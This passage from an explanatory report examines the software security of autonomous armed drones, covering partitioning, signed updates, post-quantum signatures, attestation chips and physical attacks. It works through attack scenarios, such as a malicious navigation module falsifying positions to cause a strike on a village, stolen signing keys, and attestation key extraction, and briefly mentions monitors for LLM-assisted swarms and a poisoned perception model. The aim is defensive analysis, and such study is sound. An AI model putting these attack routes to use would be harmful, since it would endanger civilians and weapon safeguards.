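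Hypervisors have flaws too. In summer 2026, researchers disclosed two in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. VPN Central's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* describes one that affects ARM processors, which are common in small drones, and could let an attacker run commands on the host. Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) describes the other, Januscape, which affects Intel and AMD processors. It involves running one virtual machine inside another, which a drone has little reason to do.

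A separation kernel is a small operating system that divides a computer into partitions and permits only the connections its designers have specified. The best-known kernel for this purpose is seL4, which is small enough for mathematicians and programmers to prove that its code enforces those limits. The proof doesn't cover the programs inside the partitions, and assumes that the processor works as specified.

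DARPA tried this approach on real aircraft in a programme called HACMS. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that a red team quickly broke into the original system and then took over the flight-control computer. In another attack, malicious software entered through a USB port, infected the data-logging program and sent the camera a command to fold away. The camera was guiding the helicopter around a location, so the crew had to abandon the mission, as an engineer explained in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

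Engineers then put the camera software and the data logging in separate partitions, each with its own copy of Linux, and isolated both from the flight-critical software. The red team spent six weeks on the new version and failed to get in. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera partition, but the team could not break out of it. The result was the same in flight with two test pilots aboard. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

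This is the strongest public evidence that partitions can confine an attacker on a military aircraft. But it comes from the agency that funded the work, and it concerns a carefully finished system, not one that receives new modules every week. The preparation also took a lot of work. On the small quadcopter that DARPA used first, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. DARPA acknowledges that these methods need scarce expertise and more work at the start than ordinary development.

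A newer project avoided most of the rewriting. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran its RapidEdge drone software, normally deployed in a Linux container, unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, but only in a simulation connected to a real processor board. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for them was unfinished, so two of its applications ran outside the protected board.

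| | Containers | Virtual machines | Separation kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Weakest: one flaw in the shared kernel can expose every module | Stronger: an attacker must also break the hypervisor | Strongest, if the designers allow only the right connections |
| Speed | Close to that of an ordinary program | Slower to start, and uses more memory | Very fast kernel, but using several cores can be difficult |
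| Updating | Easy to replace one module; a kernel fix affects all of them | Each machine has its own operating system to maintain | Easy inside a partition; a new connection needs fresh analysis |

An owner can combine these methods by keeping perception and planning in containers inside one partition, where developers can replace them often, and putting the weapon-release logic in another partition that seldom changes. An update to the perception model would then not change the partition boundaries or the release code.

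### Can a bad navigation module fire the weapon?

A navigation module should never be able to command weapon release. Suppose the module's supplier sends the hypothetical fleet an update containing harmful code, and the drones install it.

In the simplest design, the five containers share a bus with no access rules. An attacker who controlled the navigation module could use it to send a release command, or a false message that the operator had approved the strike. Even if the containers worked perfectly, they would not prevent this, because the attacker could send either message without leaving the navigation module's container.

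Access rules on the bus would block both messages. The attacker would then need a flaw like Copy Fail to escape from the container, take control of the kernel, and steal another module's key or change the release logic. That is much harder, but the drone's safety would depend on how recently its owner had updated the kernel.

With a separation kernel, the designers can prevent the navigation partition from sending commands to the release logic, so full control of navigation would no longer be enough to release the weapon. They could go further and put the release logic, along with the control a person uses to stop the strike, on its own small processor. The Air Force already has separate interface standards for autonomy and for weapons, which should make it easier to keep these functions apart. Separate standards don't guarantee separate processors, though. If the mission software is allowed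 to send release commands, an attacker could also target that software instead of navigation.

Even under the strictest of these designs, the harmful navigation module could cause a strike in the wrong place by reporting false positions, without breaking any access rule or sending a release command. Before the warhead can arm, the release logic checks whether the drone is inside the permitted area, using the position that navigation supplies. If the module shifts every position by three kilometres, a drone over a village outside the area could appear to be inside it. The planner might then choose a target in the village, and an operator looking at the wrong place on a map might approve it.

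A second source of position would make this much harder. The release logic could compare the position from navigation with one from a separate motion sensor, or from landmarks in the camera image, and block arming if the two differed by more than, say, 200 metres. The second source should run in another partition and use different code, because otherwise the same flaw could corrupt both.

The fleet's testers can check all of this in advance, much as DARPA did with the helicopter's camera. They can take full control of the navigation module on a bench, replace the warhead with a lamp, and try to light the lamp with forged commands and then with false positions. They should repeat the test whenever an update changes the kernel, the bus rules or the release logic, since any of those changes could reopen a route to the warhead.

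## How does a weapon tell a genuine update from a false one?

Partitions inside a drone can't protect it from an update that replaces them, so the drone has to check every update before installing it. Nearly all such checks, including the hypothetical fleet's, start with code signing, the use of digital signatures to approve software. A drone that checks these signatures will reject a file that an enemy wrote or altered, even if the enemy controls the radio link or the server that stores the updates.

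### What one signing key leaves open

If an enemy steals the only signing key, every drone will accept whatever the enemy signs. A signature also does not protect against harmful code inserted before signing, as happened at SolarWinds.

Other attacks don't require a stolen key. In a rollback attack, an enemy who kept a copy of version 12 could send it to a drone running version 14 and bring back the flaws that later versions fixed, because the old version's signature is still valid. In a freeze attack, the enemy keeps presenting version 14 as the newest after version 15 has come out. Crews usually notice jamming, but they may miss a freeze attack because the drone appears to be up to date.

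A mix-and-match attack combines genuine parts from different releases. Suppose the perception model in version 14 labels military trucks as category 3, while the model in version 15 uses category 3 for buses and category 4 for military trucks. A drone running the version 15 model with the version 14 planner would treat buses as military trucks, even though both parts have valid signatures.

### The Update Framework and Uptane

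The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that addresses all of these attacks. Its designers assume that somebody will eventually steal a key, and they try to limit what the thief can do with it. According to The Update Framework's *Security*, trust should expire unless someone renews it, and no party should have more of it than its job requires. TUF therefore divides signing among four roles:

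- the root role signs the list of keys that every role may use, and can replace a stolen key
- the targets role signs the hash and size of each update file
- the snapshot role signs a list of the versions that belong together, which prevents mix-and-match attacks
- the timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is newest, which exposes a freeze

Each signed statement carries a version number and an expiry date. A drone rejects any statement that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted. Officials seldom need the root and targets keys, so they can keep them offline, for example on a device in a safe. The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server. Someone who stole only the timestamp key could hide new updates for a while but could not make a drone install new code.

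Uptane adapts TUF to cars and trucks, and its standard also lists military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses. Uptane has two repositories, servers that hold software or signed statements about it. People control the Image repository, which holds the software and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automatic and signs an instruction telling each vehicle which software to install. A vehicle installs a file only if the signed statements from both repositories match.

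An intruder who took over the fleet's Director could therefore choose among genuine files but not add a harmful one. The intruder might still pick an old file or one meant for a different aircraft. To prevent this, Uptane recommends but doesn't require that each file's signed description include a release counter and a list of compatible hardware.

Uptane's designers assume that an attacker never controls both repositories, and they leave attacks on the build system out of scope. Some small processors can't perform all the checks. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that these processors may check only the Director's statements, so they lose the protection of the second repository. A drone's motor controller might be one such processor.

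### Three updates arrive at a drone

Suppose five officials each hold a signing key, and a drone on version 14 needs valid signatures from any three of them.

| What arrives | Valid signatures | Version check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged version 15 | None | Not reached | The drone rejects it |
| Genuine version 12 | Three | 12 is lower than 14 | The drone rejects it |
| Version 15 signed with two stolen keys | Two | Not reached | The drone rejects it |

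A genuine version 15 with three signatures would pass both checks. The drone would then check the expiry date and compare the file's hash with the signed hash.

The version number has to be part of the signed data, or an enemy could relabel version 12 as version 16. The drone also has to count different keys instead of signatures, because someone with two stolen keys can produce a third signature by signing twice with one of them.

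If each key had a 5 percent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, a fleet with a single key would face a 5 percent risk. The chance that an enemy obtains at least three of five keys is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent

These figures are invented, and the benefit disappears if all five keys are on the same server. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but one official who lost a key would hold up every update.

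An enemy who obtained three keys could also block later updates. The Update Framework describes a fast-forward attack, in which the attacker raises the version number so far that the weapon rejects genuine updates as old. The owner would then have to replace the stolen keys and reset the version number.

### Weeks without a connection

Expiry dates work well for a car that connects every day. A drone might spend three weeks in a crate near the front.

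If the timestamp statement lasts seven days and drones can't fly without a valid one, an enemy who blocked the link for a week could ground all 400 drones near the front. A 90-day statement would let the drones keep flying but give the enemy longer to exploit an old flaw. For example, version 15 might fix a flaw in the radio software and come out the day after the drones receive a statement that version 14 is the newest. The enemy could then keep them on version 14 for another 89 days by replaying that statement.

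The owner can limit both problems by separating permission to fly from permission to install. A drone with an expired statement could keep flying on version 14 but refuse new software and show the crew how old its information is. The crew could then fetch a fresh statement without the 50-megabyte model. The statement is only a few kilobytes and fits on a memory card or in the operator's control unit.

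The drone could also lose functions in stages. After seven days without a fresh statement, a person might have to approve every strike, and after 30 days the drone might fly only reconnaissance missions. A commander could sign an extension for particular drones in an emergency, though extensions could easily become routine.

Drones that stay offline also miss key changes, as Uptane warns. If an enemy steals three keys and the owner replaces them the next day, a drone that reconnects after three weeks will have accepted the stolen keys for 20 days too long. It needs the new list of keys before it accepts anything else.

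These checks depend on the drone's clock. Uptane requires a secure source of time, but many drones get the time from satellite navigation, which an enemy can fake. Setting the clock back a month makes an expired statement look valid, and setting it forward a year makes every statement look expired. A drone can store the latest signed time it has received and reject any earlier time. A small battery-powered clock would help it detect a jump forward.

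### Returning to the last working version

The fleet's drones use two-slot installation, which keeps the old version as a fallback. This protects against bad software and power failures during the update, so crews don't have to collect drones that won't start. But it doubles the storage needed, from two gigabytes to four if the update replaces all the software. Uptane notes that some vehicle computers don't have enough storage to undo a bad installation.

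Automatic return to the previous version can conflict with rollback protection. Suppose a drone installs version 15 and immediately records 15 as the lowest version it will accept. If version 15 then fails its self-test, the drone has to reject the working copy of version 14 in its other slot and can't start.

The usual solution is to raise the minimum only after the self-test succeeds. But an enemy who can make the test fail can keep the drone on version 14. If the test requires radio contact, for example, jamming would make it fail. The self-test should therefore depend on things an enemy can't easily influence, such as whether the model labels a set of stored pictures correctly.

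Some faults appear only after the self-test. If crews discover two days later that version 15 reports civilian lorries as military trucks, the drones will by then refuse version 14. Officials can re-release the contents of version 14 as version 16, with new signatures. A drone that still has the old copy in its spare slot needs only the new signed statements, because it can check that copy against the signed hash.

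Another option is a separate security minimum, which officials raise only when a release fixes a flaw that the enemy could exploit. With a minimum of 13, a drone on version 15 could return to version 14 at once but would still reject version 12. The drone should keep the minimum in protected hardware that can only count upwards, or an attacker who took over its software could lower it.

### Flaws that researchers have found

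The published security analyses of these schemes concern cars and general-purpose software, not weapons. In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) examined UniSUF, a newer update design for cars. Using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a system for possible attacks, they found that the design kept secret data confidential, accepted only authentic software and prevented a return to older versions.

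The proof covers the design, not the code a manufacturer would write. It assumes an attacker who can read, change and insert messages but can delay them only for a limited time, whereas a jammer near the front might block messages for weeks. One of the researchers also works for Volvo and helped develop UniSUF.

Uptane has had more outside scrutiny. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites early findings that Uptane was open to rollback during installation. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Lorch and colleagues, who found all five previously known vulnerabilities and six new ones. The body responsible for the standard acknowledged the new ones. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues tested a working version of Uptane on hardware. Its defences worked against the attacks they modelled, but freeze attacks became possible when a developer left out the expiry checks,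 as the owner of a fleet that is often offline might be tempted to do.

Programmers have also made mistakes in TUF software. Cybersecurity Help describes a flaw in the version written in the Go language, which checked for rollback incorrectly and let an attacker make clients install older software. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes a flaw in another TUF program, tough. During a rollback, tough saved the wrong timestamp information, which could block the next update until someone cleared it. On a drone far from a technician, the effect would be much like a freeze.

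For a contest at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, Red Balloon Security set up TUF on a real vehicle control unit and deliberately added mistakes. The company's *Hacking Secure Software Update Systems* describes how an error in the surrounding code let contestants install an older version, although TUF itself worked correctly. In the second challenge, three roles shared one weak key, so breaking it defeated the separation between them. Because the mistakes were planted, the contest can't show how common they are, and the company sells a product that monitors devices for tampering. But the flaw in the Go version shows that real developers make errors with the same result.

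### Why the signatures must resist quantum computers

Most signatures now in use rely on RSA or elliptic curves. With either, an ordinary computer should take far too long to calculate the secret key from the public key, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. An enemy with such a machine could read the public key from a captured drone, calculate the secret key, and sign updates for the rest of the fleet.

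An enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, but a forged signature is useful only while some weapon still accepts the key. A computer built in the 2030s that can forge signatures is therefore little threat to a one-way drone that will fly next week. But a reusable aircraft bought in 2027 may still be in service then, and the signing key for a long production run of cheap drones may still be in use.

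The signature algorithm may be impossible to replace later because designers often store the key that checks a device's firmware (the built-in software that starts it) in hardware that cannot be rewritten. For this reason, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told owners to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

### The US timetable

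The NSA sets the rules for national security systems, which under US law include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The guide *CNSA 2.0* describes the NSA's timetable, and Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* gives the final date.

| Date | Requirement for national security systems |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Developers should prefer quantum-resistant algorithms when signing software and firmware |
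| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support these algorithms unless the purchase documents note an exception |
| 2030 | Developers must sign software and firmware only with these algorithms |
| 2033 | Owners must have updated or replaced older equipment |
| 2035 | All national security systems must be quantum-resistant |

Other federal systems have a separate schedule, and news reports disagree about it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that an executive order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the order kept 2035 as the final date but set a 2031 deadline for signatures on the most important systems. The White House budget office (OMB), in its memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), tells agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible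 by the end of 2030, wording that fits the second account better.

For signing software, the NSA permits LMS and XMSS, which rely on hash functions, and ML-DSA-87, which relies on lattices (regular grids in many dimensions). An LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. A small LMS key allows 1,024 signatures. That is enough for one release a week for almost 20 years, but signing a separate daily instruction for each of 1,000 drones would use them up on the second day. LMS therefore suits the fleet's Image repository, which signs releases, and ML-DSA suits its Director, which signs instructions for each drone.

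An ML-DSA-87 signature is also much larger than a common elliptic-curve signature, at about 4.6 kilobytes rather than 64 bytes. Three of them would add only about a tenth of a second to a transfer over the fleet's one-megabit link, but the smallest processors might have difficulty checking them.

### The findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems related to ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had studied it beforehand. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks require, and those are already impractical.

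The result matters to the theory because the attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows. ML-DSA keeps that dimension at 256 in every version and adds components for extra strength. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will affect the standards. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant algorithms, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and making algorithms easy to replace.

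Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that some systems already sign software with ML-DSA and advises their owners to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. The attack doesn't apply to LMS or XMSS, which don't use lattices.

On 2 December, NSA issued a second warning, announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and telling owners of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research. NSA left its lattice standards unchanged, which suggests that the warning concerned something else.

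The NSA told owners to look for several older algorithms, including the elliptic curves P-256 and Ed25519, but left RSA and the larger curve P-384 off its list. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from this that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably through an attack that needs no quantum computer. But Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't call any of the listed algorithms broken or weakened in its guidance, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway.

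On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. It too urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

None of these findings or statements demonstrates that someone can forge an update signature. They are no reason to abandon ML-DSA, and waiting for a better algorithm would leave weapons on older ones for longer. If Valsorda is right, the drones most at risk are those whose makers chose P-256 or Ed25519. Makers of cheap drones outside the NSA's rules may well have done so, and Uptane's standard gives both as examples of signing methods.

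Requiring three of five signatures would not protect such a drone. An enemy who can calculate one secret key from its public key can calculate the other four the same way, and sign a version 16 that passes every check. Requiring both an LMS signature and an ML-DSA signature on each update would be safer, because the enemy would have to break two schemes that rely on unrelated mathematics.

The fleet's owner has to make the change while the old signatures are still trustworthy, because the drones will use their old public keys to check the update that installs the new ones. That update must also make the drones stop accepting the old keys, since a drone that accepts either kind is only as safe as the weaker one. Valsorda suggests RSA-3072 or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that can't yet use ML-DSA. The 35 drones that never confirmed their last update may miss this one too, so technicians should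 install the new keys by cable before anyone launches those drones. If a drone's old key is fixed in its hardware, they will have to replace the part or retire the drone.

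## What can an attestation chip prove?

After installing an update, a drone reports its new version number, but harmful software on the drone could report the same number. When 940 drones in the hypothetical fleet reported installing the striped-truck model, headquarters had only the drones' own software to rely on. An attestation chip, which is a protected chip or a protected part of a processor, would provide better evidence. It holds cryptographic keys and signs reports of which software the device has loaded. Headquarters can compare each report with a list of approved software.

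### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot stops unapproved software from running when a device starts. A small program built permanently into the hardware checks the signature on the boot loader, which loads the operating system. The boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel can check the containers. If a signature is wrong, the device does not run that component. Update checks also use signatures, but secure boot checks them at every start, so it can catch a file that someone altered after installation.

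Measured boot records the hash of each component as the device loads it, but doesn't block anything. The attestation chip keeps a summary of the record. In attestation, the device sends that summary, signed by the chip, to someone else. The most common attestation chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes as "an observer by design". Another program or a person has to request the TPM's report and act on it.

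A weapon can use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot works without a radio link, but if someone turns it off, the drone may start normally and its crew may not notice. Measured boot records the secure boot settings, so attestation would reveal the change. In *Hidden Risks of UEFI Secure Boot* (2026), the defence electronics supplier Mercury argues that secure boot leaves important configuration data unchecked and can accept old kernels whose signatures are still valid. Mercury is advertising its own alternative, but old kernels do pose the same rollback problem as old updates.

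*Automotive Software Attestation* (Kaster, 2024), a dissertation on civilian cars, explains that low-power controllers can't check all their memory before they have to start working. It proposes checking a randomly chosen pattern of memory at each start. As an illustration, if each check had a 60 percent chance of catching an altered program, three starts would catch it 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent of the time. This suits a car that starts thousands of times better than a one-way drone, which may start only for a few tests and one flight.

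### From a hash to a verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is an informational document, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It divides attestation among three main roles. A device reports on its own software, a verifier compares the report with approved values and issues a verdict, and a "relying party" decides how to act on the verdict. In the hypothetical fleet, the device is a drone, the verifier is a server at headquarters, and the relying party could be the launch controller, which refuses to launch a drone that fails.

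The chip contains a register that returns to a fixed starting value, such as zero, whenever the drone restarts. Before each component runs, the one already running computes its hash and passes it to the chip, which updates the register:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. Software can add another hash to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. An altered component can't erase the evidence that it was loaded either, because the previous component measured it before it ran. The record is reliable only if the first component is, because no earlier component measures it.

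Real hashes are very long, so this example uses three-digit numbers and a toy rule. The chip multiplies the old register value by seven, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. An attacker has altered the navigation container on one drone.

| Component, in loading order | Approved hash | Register on a clean drone | Hash on the altered drone | Register on the altered drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
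| Boot loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 087 | 971 | 087 | 971 |
| Navigation container | 655 | 452 | 349 | 146 |
| Perception container | 230 | 394 | 230 | 252 |

The perception container is the same on both drones, but the final registers differ. An attacker could easily find another set of numbers that ends in 394 with the toy rule, but this would take far too long with a modern hash function.

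Headquarters now sends the drone a fresh random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge and the register together, and the verifier checks the signature and both values. The clean drone reports 394 and passes, while the altered one reports 252 and fails. The challenge prevents the altered drone from passing with a report from before the attack. If the drone also sends the separate hashes, the verifier can recompute the register from them and see that the navigation container was altered.

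The altered drone might also forward the challenge to a clean drone and return that drone's answer. To prevent this, each chip needs its own key, and the verifier has to know which drone contains which chip. *Aircraft Hardware Identity*, a draft design from the American drone company DroneUp, uses two certificates. In one, the chip's manufacturer confirms that the chip is genuine, and in the other, the drone's manufacturer confirms that it installed that chip in that drone.

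### A harmful update that passes

Suppose the attacker breaks into the build server instead and inserts the same code before officials sign the release. The developers unknowingly publish 349 as the approved hash for the navigation container and 252 as the expected register value. Every drone that installs the update reports 252 and passes. If the verifier accepts only the newest release, a drone still running the harmless version reports 394 and fails.

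The chips have worked correctly in this example. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a protected environment in server processors, explains, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The SolarWinds update would also have passed attestation, because it was the official release. A perception model that someone poisoned during training would have passed too.

Attestation also misses anything the drone doesn't measure. DroneUp's draft lists registers for the firmware, its configuration, the boot loader, the secure boot state, and the operating system's kernel and modules. Designers of an autonomous weapon would have to add the containers, the model weights and the settings files. Otherwise, the attestation report would not change if someone lowered the score required to flag a truck. DroneUp also warns that the chip can't inspect the inside of the main processor, the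 radio or the flight controller, so it would not detect a backdoor built into one of those chips.

The report describes only what the drone loaded at start-up. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the radio software an hour later, the register doesn't change. In *ESAU*, a study of attestation for groups of small civilian devices, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker can strike between a successful check and the device's next use. Kaster adds that the correct software may be present in a car but not in control of it. He proposes including running times and fault codes in the report, which could reveal that another program has taken over.

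### How updates multiply the valid combinations

Every update changes the register values, so the approved list must change too. In DroneUp's design, the manufacturer publishes the expected values with each signed update. A drone keeps its approved status if it reports those values; otherwise it becomes "Revoked" until someone investigates. DroneUp hasn't yet chosen a format for publishing the values. The NSA wrote in 2024 that few vendors published approved hashes, and IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a common format that was still a draft in early 2026.

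Interchangeable modules make the list much longer. If a drone has five modules and the owner allows three versions of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 valid combinations, each with its own final register value. Loading order also affects this value. If the five modules could start in any order, each combination would have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible values, for a total of 29,160. Starting the modules in a fixed order keeps the total at 243.

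The verifier could instead check the hash of each module separately, which requires a list of only 15 hashes. But it would accept all 243 combinations, including mixtures like the one that could make a drone treat buses as military trucks. If the developers have tested only three complete releases, the verifier should accept only those three sets. This would also detect drones that had installed only part of an update.

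Another approach is to attest to a property of the software instead of its exact identity. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a protected computer inspects the software and issues a certificate. For the fleet, a certificate might confirm that a navigation module contains no code for sending release commands. Many versions could qualify, which would shorten the approved list, but someone who could forge the certificates could get any module accepted. The paper therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the computer, so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access to it.

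### Types of attestation chip

| Type | Main advantage | Main weakness | Possible use on a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security chip | Often has strong tamper protection and certification | An attacker may be able to listen to its connection with the processor | The main computer |
| Protected area of a processor | Can run whole programs out of the operating system's reach | Shares hardware, and possibly flaws, with the rest of the processor | Measuring software as it runs |
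| Minimal scheme for small devices | Needs only a little protected storage and a few hardware rules | Less protection against physical attack | A motor controller |

Manufacturers can also build a TPM into the main processor. This leaves less wiring for an attacker to tap, but the NSA says built-in TPMs may have lower security certification and are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as power use. The NSA doesn't consider either type better for every mission. DroneUp prefers separate chips. For drones without such hardware, it allows an encrypted store in software but gives those drones a lower trust rating.

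An attestation chip is light and uses little power. DroneUp's design figures are a weight of 0.3 to 1 gram for a separate chip and a current of 10 to 20 milliamps while it signs. At 20 milliamps and 3.3 volts, half a second of signing uses 0.033 joules. A 20-watt-hour drone battery holds 72,000 joules, enough to sign about two million reports. The voltage, signing time and battery size are assumptions, but the result would be similar for any small drone.

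Some attestation schemes for small devices need no special hardware. The verifier asks the device to compute a value from its memory and measures how long it takes to answer. An altered device has to fetch the original code from where the attacker has hidden it, so it answers more slowly. Hsu and colleagues consider the timing assumptions unrealistic for today's networks of small devices. These schemes would be even less suitable for a drone on a jammed radio link, where a late answer could have many causes.

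The chip's own signature algorithm may also need replacing. DroneUp requires support for P-256, one of the elliptic curves on the NSA's December 2026 list. An enemy who could break P-256 could forge a drone's reports without capturing the drone. The NSA recommended in 2024 that TPMs move to quantum-resistant algorithms.

### Checking software while it runs

An attacker can take over a program without changing its files. A flaw in the video decoder, for example, might let the attacker run pieces of the existing code in a harmful order. Control-flow attestation looks for this by recording the jumps a program makes as it runs, and a protected part of the processor signs the record.

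*ENOLA* (2025) and *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describe designs for microcontrollers, the small processors that might run a drone's motors. Both assume that the attacker can't enter the protected part. The second is for single-core chips without an operating system and requires that the program's code not change while it runs. A Linux computer running five containers and a neural network would be much harder to check this way. Even a perfect record of a program's jumps would miss some attacks. For example, if an enemy sends false satellite signals, the navigation module may follow its normal path and still compute the wrong position.

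A drone can also check the commands it receives. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) tested such checks on simulated drones running the autopilots ArduPilot and PX4, with missions of 100 waypoints. Messages in the test took less than 30 microseconds, so the checks added little time even though they increased the delay by a large percentage. A real radio link typically takes two to five milliseconds, so the extra delay should matter less in flight.

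### Checking a whole swarm

Checking drones one after another takes too long for a large swarm. If each check took half a second, 400 drones would take 200 seconds. Swarm attestation shares the work among the drones. In SEDA, the first such scheme, devices form a tree. Each device combines its own result with those from the devices below it and passes the combined result up. If each drone had at most two others directly below it, 400 drones would fit into nine levels. At 50 milliseconds per level in each direction, plus half a second for all the drones to measure themselves at once, the check would take about 1.4 seconds. The times in this example are invented.

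Later schemes use less radio time. In one method, Hsu and colleagues combine many drones' authentication codes into a single code no longer than one drone's, but checking it still takes more work as the number of drones grows.

In a tree, if one of the two drones just below the root crashed, the reports from nearly half the swarm could be lost. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists schemes that cope better with moving drones and changing connections, including one designed for drone swarms. It also covers ESDRA, a scheme in which several neighbours check each device, so one failure does less harm.

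Some researchers have also tried to detect captured devices. Taking a device apart takes time, so each device regularly sends its neighbours a short "heartbeat" message, and the neighbours report any device that stays silent for too long. On a battlefield, a silent drone could also be jammed, out of range or destroyed, so the fleet's owner would have to treat every silent drone as possibly captured.

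Even if every drone runs approved software, the swarm can misbehave. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) tested monitors that look for this in reconnaissance swarms. The monitors detected violations of mission rules even when checks on every individual platform found nothing wrong, and they withheld the all-clear when communications were contested. Checking up to 1,000 platforms took less than two milliseconds. The typical delay from an event to a verdict was 3.7 milliseconds on a good link and 42 milliseconds on a degraded one. These monitors check behaviour and don't verify software, so they could complement attestation but not replace it.

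### Physical attacks and captured drones

In 2025, researchers demonstrated three physical attacks on the protected areas of server processors. One, WireTap, disclosed in September, took less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to obtain a signing key that could forge reports, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. In October, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described another attack in *TEE.fail*, which extended the work to newer memory, also for less than $1,000, though earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates, which let them sign a report describing any software they chose.

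A third attack, Battering RAM, changed how a computer addresses its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Battering RAM and TEE.fail both require someone to install a device inside the machine, which makes guarded data centres harder to attack.

Neither manufacturer has promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company's technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption in its current processors with an update.

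*Hello Again* (November 2026) demonstrates a newer attack on rollback protection. The attack used a custom circuit board to defeat the counters that stop an attacker from restoring old security data on Intel and AMD laptops. The work took considerable technical effort. On AMD machines, the attack worked even if the memory chip holding the counter had no flaw of its own. A drone that relies on a similar counter to reject old software could have the same weakness.

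These attacks targeted servers and laptops, and a drone's computer may use different processors and memory. But an enemy can study a captured drone for months. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a well-equipped laboratory can carry out about two dozen types of physical attack on a working system.

If each drone's chip has its own key, an enemy who extracts a key can impersonate only the drone it came from. Headquarters can limit the damage by removing missing drones from its list.

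The perception model is harder to protect because a thief needs only one copy. A chip can withhold the model's decryption key unless the register has the approved value. But an enemy who captures an undamaged drone could start its approved software and intercept the key as it travels from the chip to the processor. The NSA warns of this attack on laptops whose chip is separate from the processor, and recommends also requiring a PIN, as one Ukrainian targeting module does.

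Anti-tamper measures can make a captured drone less useful. DroneUp's *Threat Model* proposes chips that erase their keys when they detect tampering. Mercury's *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* suggests that a drone could erase its data as soon as it loses contact. Drones near the front lose contact so often that this erasure could ruin missions, and an enemy could trigger it by jamming. It would be safer to erase the data when someone opens the drone's case.

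The Pentagon's Anti-Tamper Executive Agency gives guidance on the physical security of military systems, according to the *Trusted Computing Book* (2023) from the defence electronics maker Curtiss-Wright. Protection is easier to justify for an expensive aircraft than for a cheap drone. An executive at the chip-design company Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that the defence sector buys fewer chips than commercial customers do and that the government pays for the added security. A maker of thousands of one-way drones has a tighter budget, and the enemy is more likely to capture its products.

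### What to do when the check fails

Birkholz and colleagues list three ways attestation can fail: the report doesn't match the approved values, the relying party rejects the verdict, or the verifier can't be reached. Only the first suggests tampering. An unreachable verifier may just mean the link is down, so a weapon should respond differently to each failure.

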